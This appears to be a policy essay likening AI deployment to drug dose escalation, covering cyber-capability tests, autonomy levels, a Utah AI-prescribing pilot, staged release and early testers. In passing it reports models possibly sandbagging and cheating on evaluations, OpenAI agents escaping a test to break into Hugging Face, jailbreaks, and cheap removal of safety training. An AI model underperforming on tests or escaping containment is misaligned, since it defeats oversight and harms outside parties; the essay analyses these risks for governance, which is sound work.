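The jump between the same two models is smaller on tests that score many separate challenges. This table compares the Zero Energy result with results from two of the three sets of hacking tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
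| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, which suggests that people's idea of difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

The steep curve may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, because a criminal who wants to take over a network gains little from completing only most of the steps. A developer that watched only the average score on separate challenges could see moderate progress and miss the point at which whole attacks start to work.

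With only two points on the curve, though, nobody can tell whether a small increase in ability caused the change or whether GPT-6 Astra was a very large step. A model between the two might have succeeded half the time. Zero Energy also can't rank models that succeed every time, so AISI will need a harder range to measure further progress. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete would slightly more than double in five months, which is how long Zero Energy took to build.

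### Errors in the reading

A test may show less than a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. To avoid this, METR first tries the model on a small practice set, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability before running the main tests. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting. The zero in the table is therefore a result for one budget and one setup. Under-elicitation can lead a developer to scale too far, just as a blood test that reads too low might lead doctors to raise the dose too far.

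A model may notice signs of a test, such as an invented company or unusually tidy instructions, and behave differently than it would in real use. In the worst case, it would deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. Pharmacology has no good equivalent, because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) concluded that it was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. This method works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

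Benchmarks can also show the best a model can do without showing how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it around questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, the arithmetic behind the drop applies widely. A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in four independent tries, but will be right all four times only about 89% of the time.

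The harm determines which of these numbers a developer needs. An attacker can often try again. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, ten independent attempts would give it a 97% chance of at least one success, although on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders. If a model manages a hospital's medicine orders, a single failure may hurt someone, so its worst performance matters more than its best.

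### A reading that guides the dose

A developer could in principle treat capability as the dose by testing a model repeatedly during training and stopping when it reached a chosen level. Doctors do something similar when they adjust an infusion to hold a drug at a target level in the blood. Their blood tests are fast compared with the changes they are trying to control, but METR's evaluations take weeks, and a single Zero Energy run can take days. A training run could pass through a steep rise in capability before the results came back.

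Lowering capability is also difficult. A developer can limit how long a model may reason, but it has no reliable way to remove one dangerous ability and leave the rest intact. Safeguards make the ability harder for users to reach but don't remove it. A developer can try to predict capability before training, but this gives it less control than the CC-3 committee has over the next infusion.

Measured capability works better as a reading used to set the dose than as the dose itself. Doctors prescribe lithium in milligrams, measure its level in the blood and use the result to adjust the next dose. A developer can likewise test a model and then decide who may use it and what it may do. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. It tightened the safeguards on the public version and kept a more permissive version for approved security professionals.

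Because under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance both make a model look safer than it is, such decisions should rest on the highest capability consistent with the evidence, even when the best estimate is lower. OpenAI did roughly this before releasing the first Astra model, when it announced after preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level.

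## Autonomy and tool permissions as the dose

An agent acts through the software around it, and whoever controls that software can expand or restrict what the agent may do. These permissions resemble a dose more closely than compute or capability does, because people set them after training and testing the model and can change them without altering its weights.

### What an agent can receive in steps

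Read access lets an agent open files, emails or databases. It may begin with one folder and grow to cover all of a company's records. Write access lets the agent change or delete them, and a cautious owner starts by letting it work on copies. Code execution lets the agent run programs, at first in a sandbox sealed off from other computers and later on machines that a business depends on. Network access can range from a short list of approved websites to the open internet. An agent that may spend money can have one limit for each purchase and another for each month. The owner can also decide how long the agent may run before a person checks its work, and how many copies of the agent may run at once.

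*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's "agency", which is what it is able to do, from its "autonomy", which is how far its designers let it work without the user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that asks for the user's opinion before it acts has more agency and less autonomy.

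### Scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences |
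| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can only watch |

In their running example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1, the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2, the user and agent divide the reading and data analysis, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent writes and carries out the plan, asking the user which literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work directly.

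*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to help companies sort the agents they build for themselves into risk tiers, with stricter controls at higher levels. An older scale, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, ties autonomy to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI becomes more general. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately for any given model. Permissions can serve as a dose only if Feng and colleagues are at least roughly right, because no one could set autonomy separately if it simply followed from capability.

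### How much autonomy users grant

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic studied millions of interactions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and with its public programming interface. By default, Claude Code then asked users to approve each action. According to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems.

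The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so it was probably due in good part to users changing what they allowed. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's conclusion that users were granting less latitude than the models could handle. The comparison between beginners and experienced users is weak because it leaves out people who quit before completing 750 sessions, who may include those whose files the agent ruined in the first week.

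Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode in Claude Code for users on most plans, so an automated check now replaces most of their approvals (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The company found that people approved 97% of permission prompts, and argues that manual review can become a habit. That seems likely, since Anthropic says people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it has a commercial interest in that result, since business customers who adopted the mode completed about 25% more code changes.

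Making auto mode the default raises the dose for a great many people on the same day. Earlier users were a kind of first cohort, but they had chosen auto mode and were probably more experienced than the people who now get it automatically.

### Raising permissions on one unchanged model

Permissions meet most of the tests for a dose variable. The owner sets them before the agent acts, can give one user's agent more than another's, and can withdraw them within seconds. Withdrawing them stops further actions but does not undo emails or payments already sent, much as stopping an infusion does not remove the drug already in the blood.

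Autonomy and tool permissions also avoid the most serious objection to using training compute as the dose, which is that each new model may be a new compound. The same weights can run at level 1 one week and level 3 the next. Doctors sometimes raise the dose within a single patient in the same way, as with the priming doses in the CC-3 trial. Because the patient is the same, differences between patients can't explain a change in side effects.

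A known drawback of this method is that harm seen at the higher dose may be a late effect of the lower one. Similarly, if an agent introduced an error into a database while it had few permissions, the damage may appear only after the owner has granted more. The supervisor also changes, because someone who has approved a thousand harmless actions may read the next one less carefully.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to inform other developers and agents how an agent behaves. A certificate listing the highest autonomy level at which an agent had proved safe would resemble a licensed maximum dose. A developer could then earn a higher certificate with evidence from the level below.

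### No common unit

Some permissions have natural units, such as dollars, hours and copies, but nobody can say how many dollars of spending authority equal an hour without review. Feng's levels don't solve this, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that pays invoices could both run at level 4.

Permission settings, like the drug combinations that Brock and colleagues described, often have no clear ranking. If each of the seven permissions above is either on or off, there are 2^7, or 128, possible settings and 8,128 pairs of settings. One setting clearly ranks above another only if it includes all of the other's permissions and at least one more, which is true of 3^7 − 2^7 = 2,059 pairs, about a quarter. For the rest, such as an agent with read and network access compared with one that can write files and run code, the ranking depends on the job.

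A developer can give the steps a clear order by adding permissions in a fixed sequence, so that each step includes all the earlier ones. The steps can still be very unequal in size, because permissions combine. An agent needs both access to confidential files and access to the network to leak those files, so whichever permission comes second creates the danger. Running more copies of an agent also multiplies the effect of its other permissions. If 200 agents each have a spending limit of $50, they can spend $10,000 in total, and a person who can review one agent's work can't review the work of all 200. Testing each permission alone would miss these effects.

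An agent may also end up with access that nobody meant to grant. A folder of ordinary documents may contain a password, or an administrator may have misconfigured the sandbox. An agent may also break into systems outside its test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The list of permissions then records only the access the owner intended. In a drug trial, a vial that holds 50 micrograms can't deliver 4,000, so the committee has far more reason to trust the dose on the label.

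### The Nolla Health pilot

A state-approved pilot in Utah comes unusually close to dose escalation with permissions as the dose. An AI system from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults there since 5 October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

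*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which gives more detail.

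| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

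The accounts differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage adds about 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600. A trial protocol would have to specify these details before the first patient enrolled.

The dose here is the AI's freedom from review. The treatments and the kind of patient stay the same from stage to stage, so if the company doesn't change the model either, only the supervision changes. The first 100 patients receive hardly any dose, because the AI proposes and two physicians decide. The 101st patient is the first to depend on the AI's judgement alone, and hundreds more may follow without a pause, so the second stage has no sentinel in the CC-3 sense. Having no sentinel is probably acceptable for an acne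 cream, but it would be reckless for a drug like CC-3.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law of 24 November 2026 that could provide a scale for this kind of dose. The law would sort clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a clinician's decision. A directive system acts before review but follows an approved written protocol, while an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft does not count sampling, or checks made after the output has reached the patient, as meaningful review. Only Nolla's first stage would meet that standard, so the large step on this scale comes after patient 100. The later move from full to partial checking mainly makes errors harder to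 find.

The observation windows last four and eight weeks, with weekly patient check-ins. These are minimum stage lengths, whereas the CC-3 investigators watch for 21 days before setting the next dose. Unless the company stops enrolling patients some weeks before a stage ends, the last to enroll will have had little time to develop side effects when the next stage begins.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions don't establish what would send the pilot back a stage or end it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* does require applicants to outline a protocol for rolling back a phase if results get worse. Nolla's safety protocol is part of its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial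 Intelligence Policy* (2026), and any amendment needs every party's signature. This requirement applies equally to tightening and loosening the schedule, whereas the European drug rules make it easier to lengthen a review than to shorten it.

### What a hundred patients can show

If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would get through the first stage without an event about 37% of the time. Two physicians were also protecting those patients, so the first evidence about the AI acting alone comes from the second stage, where 400 patients without an event would lower the upper limit to about 0.75%.

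The agreement target works better as a filter. Assuming one prescription per patient, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95% in the first stage only about 6% of the time. But a system with a true rate of 96%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would miss the target about one time in five. Utah Department of Commerce material on another part of the same programme sets higher targets of over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

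Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The physicians see the AI's proposal before judging it and may come to approve out of habit, as users of Claude Code seem to. Two careful physicians may disagree about a patient without either being wrong. If the physician and the AI make the same error, such as mistaking a more serious skin condition for acne, it counts as agreement.

In the third stage, a 10% sample can miss mistakes that patients don't notice. If five prescriptions in a month contained such mistakes, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one. The rule that physicians review every case with a side effect helps only when someone reports the side effect.

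In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to TechTarget, the state pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The pilot continued despite the objections of the board, whose medical expertise did not give it the power to stop the escalation.

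Outside criticism may still have had some effect. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports law professor Michelle Mello's objection that there was little information on the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. Later slides from the State of Utah list an independent evaluation among the changes to the pilot. The state had also removed one drug from the list that the AI may renew, which reduced the dose slightly while the rest of the pilot continued.

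## Number of users as the dose

As the Nolla pilot moves forward, its AI operates with less review and serves more patients. In a drug trial, extra patients at the same dose only make the cohort larger, because nobody takes more of the drug when someone else joins. With AI, extra users can mean a larger cohort or a higher dose, depending on the harm.

### Larger cohort or higher dose

The number of users acts as a dose, rather than just the size of the cohort, if a person's risk rises as other people start using the model while that person's own use stays the same.

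A Nolla patient's risk doesn't depend on the number of users. If the AI's choice of cream gives one patient in 200 a bad rash, a new patient runs that risk whether the service has 100 patients or 100,000. The total number of rashes grows with the service, but the early patients' experience is still a fair guide to what later ones can expect.

By contrast, people who have never used a language model will receive more spam as more spammers use one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. These mostly hurt the people who read the text rather than those who generate it. For such harms, the number of users is a dose that the public receives. Antibiotics carry both kinds of risk, since each course can harm the patient who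 takes it and total use breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone.

Widespread use may also cause harm that hardly exists on a small scale. One trader with a faulty model loses money, but many traders whose models fail together can move the price for everyone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which AI agents faced misleading information. Tracking error was five to seven times what random noise alone produced, because the agents failed together. The experiments support treating the number of users as a dose, but they didn't establish a dose-response curve because they didn't determine how the effect grows with the number of agents.

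Developers can control the number of users fairly well while a model runs only on their own computers. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven developers disclose their release stages, which can include A/B tests (where a share of users gets the new version) and release in selected countries. The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because one customer may ask a question a week while another runs a thousand agents. The number of queries is often a closer measure.

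### What a clean result can show

Suppose n people use a product, each has the same probability p of harm, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that nobody comes to harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial had no adverse events. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

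| People exposed, none harmed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

Three healthy patients are therefore compatible with a drug that harms more than half of those who take it. The 3+3 rule lets investigators raise the dose on that evidence, and the chance that it does so is easy to work out. A clean first cohort has probability (1 − p)^3. One toxicity among the first three patients and none among the next three has probability 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3. Adding the two gives:

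P(escalate) = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

At p = 0.3, the probability of escalating is 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, objects less to this number than to the rule's lack of a stated target toxicity rate. Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017), in *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, published the escalation probabilities for their thyroid cancer trial, which ranged from 97% at a true toxicity rate of 5% to 17% at 50%. Their first patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so they enlarged the cohort to six. They then ended the study because of further blood toxicity and slow recruitment, so they weren't relying on the count alone.

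At p = 0.01 the formula gives 99.9%. A cancer doctor would accept that, because a 1% rate is far below what such trials allow. In a service with a million users, the same rate would mean harm to 10,000 people. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 exposures with no harm.

The developer would also need to notice the harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only one harmed user in ten complains, 1,000 users without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 properly examined users, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

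### Why a million users are not a million trials

All patients in a trial take the same drug, but one patient's heart trouble doesn't cause another's. Failures are more closely linked among users of an AI model. If someone publishes a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, it works for everybody on the same day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it.

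Shared errors also weaken the protection people normally get from a second opinion. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 1,000 loses all three jobs. If all three use the same screening model and it makes the same mistakes each time, one in ten does. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) analyses this problem and notes that the harm can fall repeatedly on the same people. Buying models from different companies may not solve it, because in the market simulations two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to fail together than two weak models from the same company.

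These ties change what counts as a trial. If the feared harm begins when someone publishes a working jailbreak, each trial is a period of time rather than a user. Three months without such a jailbreak count as three trials, so the table's first row applies. The chance of one in any month could still be as high as 63%, even if a million people used the model throughout.

An average can also hide a higher risk in a vulnerable group. The rule of three applies to subgroups too (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). If 1,000 of a million users are in a mental health crisis and none of the million is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3% for people in crisis, a thousand times the bound for all users.

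Rare harms are hard to detect even when exposures are independent. Suppose one query in ten million produces a dangerous answer. A trial release of 100,000 queries would have a 99% chance of producing none, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 100 daily. Each user's risk stays the same, while the chance of at least one dangerous answer rises with total use. If one such answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total number of queries acts as a dose for people other than the user.

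Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to get more from a clean test. They estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, where an ordinary test would record only whether it did so once. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still succeed one time in a thousand. If the probabilities for n queries are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

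1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities from the test, transform them so that they lie roughly on a straight line, and extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low 34% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but the method gives a developer a nonzero estimate when a simple count would give zero.

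The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers break that assumption. They choose their queries, learn from refusals and share what works. They may also be missing from the first group. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a service with 100 million users has about 100 of them. Vetting the first users makes the early group safer but even less informative about attacks.

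### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and could continue a passage of text with several believable paragraphs. OpenAI withheld it and published a much smaller version. In May the company adopted the term "staged release" for its plan to release a family of models gradually, so that people had time to study each one. The sizes below are OpenAI's later figures; it first gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million parameters.

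| 2019 | Parameters | Increase | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | | Fears of misuse, and uncertainty about whether withholding the full model was right |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Misuse risk higher than for the small model but substantially lower than for the full one |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | Talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
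| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The releases came about three months apart, and each increase in model size was proportionally smaller than the last, as in a cautious drug trial, although that pattern may just reflect the sizes OpenAI had already trained. Outside researchers studied the models between releases. By August, according to OpenAI, a Cornell study had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers scored the credibility of the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

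Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of text from the full model, but the company thought a useful detector might need 99.9% accuracy or better.

OpenAI had said in August that malicious use or a partner's finding could change its plan, but it didn't specify what kind of use or finding would. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed the sequence partly to give the field an example of a full staged release. It also had limited means of detecting harm, because anyone could download the weights and use them privately. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

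At each step, OpenAI increased the size of the model, whereas companies today increase the number of users. It released each version to the whole public at once. Partners saw the larger versions early, but OpenAI never released a version to a small group of ordinary users first.

MIT Technology Review reported early on that some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

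### Whether staging still helps

For a model that stays on the developer's computers, staged release now usually means giving it to a few people before many, or giving everyone a restricted version first. The developer can then find and fix problems while few people can exploit them. At first, it might withhold fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or offer them only to trusted users and to a group small enough to watch closely. Limits on scaffolding are hard to enforce because customers often build their own, though rate limits and monitoring would help.

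Sceptics reply that staging adds little when the other safeguards work. A developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities before release, leaves a margin for error, makes the model resistant to jailbreaks and monitors its use should already have dealt with most of the problems a narrow release would reveal. There is also no large increase in capability to phase in if the new model is barely better than those already available.

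The point about small improvements is out of date. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range showed how much one release can now change a dangerous ability. The point about safeguards is valid but limited. A developer learns how good its safeguards are partly by letting people attack them, so it can't use their success as a reason to skip the stage that would test them.

Staging helps only if someone uses the time between stages well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. Developers have little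 incentive to provide this protection themselves.

### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is a dose increase that the developer can't reverse, so the evidence gathered beforehand has to cover the widest use that could follow.

Users can also run a model without its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberately retraining the model to cause harm.

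One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last. Similarly, before giving a long-acting injection, which they can't remove, doctors sometimes give the patient tablets of the same drug to reveal an allergy while they can still stop treatment. Hosted access can expose ordinary faults, but not what people will do after retraining the model, so it can't replace the worst-case tests. The developer also may not control the timing. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

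Policymakers have not settled how much evidence this step needs. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and respond as capabilities grew. Monitoring can inform the decision about the next model, but a model can't be recalled once its weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers of release tied to concrete, testable safety criteria, with no release for a model that can't meet them.

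The best argument for publishing anyway is that withholding a model protects nobody if others can already build its equal. OpenAI applied this argument to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 in May 2019, when it believed many groups could train a similar model. The argument is much weaker for the first developer to publish the weights of a model with a new dangerous ability, because that release makes the ability available to everyone.

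## Staff, red teams and trusted testers as the first people exposed

In a drug trial, the first person to receive a new dose is called the sentinel. Whichever quantity an AI company raises, it usually exposes its own employees to the new level first, then brings in red teams, outside evaluators and a few chosen customers before the general public.

### What a sentinel does

A sentinel takes a risk alone so that several people don't take it at the same moment. Suppose a dose injures each person who takes it with probability p, and investigators plan to give it to n people. If everyone takes it together, the expected number of injuries is np. If one person goes first, and nobody else takes the dose when that person is injured, the expected number is:

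p + (1 − p)(n − 1)p

In a group of six people, a sentinel cuts the expected number of injuries from 5.4 to 1.35 if each person's risk is 90%, but only from 0.06 to 0.0595 if it is 1%. Sentinels protect other people from common harms that appear quickly, but do almost nothing about rare ones.

The method also depends on who the sentinel is. The drug must act on the sentinel's own body, so that any harm appears there. The sentinel must be told about the risk, agree to it, and be free to leave. Doctors must be close enough to notice trouble and treat it, which is why the CC-3 trial included a hospital stay. The sentinel must also be similar enough to later patients for the result to apply to them. Drug trials often compromise on this last condition by starting with healthy volunteers.

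### Harm to people who never agreed

For some harms, the user of an AI model can act as a sentinel who both suffers the harm and reports it. An employee who asks an agent to tidy a folder and loses the files will probably complain. But in deliberate misuse, the attacker is unharmed and has no reason to report anything, and the victims may never have heard of the model.

Bystanders can also be harmed when no user has bad intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including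 at Anthropic.

A person given live oral polio vaccine can pass the vaccine virus to people who never agreed to take it. The volunteer's consent doesn't protect those people, so researchers testing a new version can isolate the first volunteers until they stop shedding the virus. An AI developer that wants a safe first exposure likewise has to consider what the model can reach as well as who is using it.

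### Four groups compared

The table compares the groups that usually meet a model first. The lengths of access vary a good deal between companies.

| Group | Length of access | Likely to notice | Likely to miss | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Often weeks or months before release, then indefinitely | Everyday faults, odd behaviour by agents | Malicious or vulnerable users, slow changes | Staff, if an agent ruins their work; outsiders, if it escapes |
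| Hired red teams | Usually days or weeks | Ways around the safeguards | Ordinary accidents, attacks that take many people | Nobody, if containment holds |
| Outside evaluators | From days to an open-ended stay | Dangerous abilities, weak company practices | What the company doesn't show them, effects of wide use | Mostly outsiders |
| Selected customers | Usually weeks or months | Failures in real work | Attackers, people unlike the chosen customers | The customers, and people who depend on them |

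Staff come closest to the hospital setting, since they know how earlier models behaved and can speak in person to the people who built the new one. Their consent is weaker than a volunteer's, because an employee may not feel free to refuse a tool that the whole company uses. They are also poor judges of gradual change. They can report that an agent deleted a database, but are much less reliable on whether it has doubled the speed of their research. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. It added that, in its own earlier research, people rarely gave well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

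A red team tries to cause harm under controlled conditions, so its work is closer to the laboratory studies that come before a first human dose than to the role of a sentinel, who waits to see whether harm occurs. Red teams are well suited to testing for deliberate misuse, which ordinary employees seldom attempt, but the effort they can put in is limited. Suppose 20 people attack a model for four 40-hour weeks, or 3,200 hours in total, and a working jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average. If every hour has the same small chance of success, the team has about a 27% chance of finding one. After release, 1,000 hobbyists who each spend ten hours have about a 63% chance. Anthropic seems to have this gap in mind in its goal of having an internal red team that is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding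 flaws) combined.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for about six typical runs on its Zero Energy range if done one after another. It can fit in more by running several at once, but parallel testing won't reveal a problem that takes weeks of use to develop.

Evaluators used to work from outside the company with whatever it chose to send them, but that began to change in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently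 before approving what METR would disclose about it. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

In September, Amodei proposed a closer arrangement in which embedded evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for other companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started, and also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio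 and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

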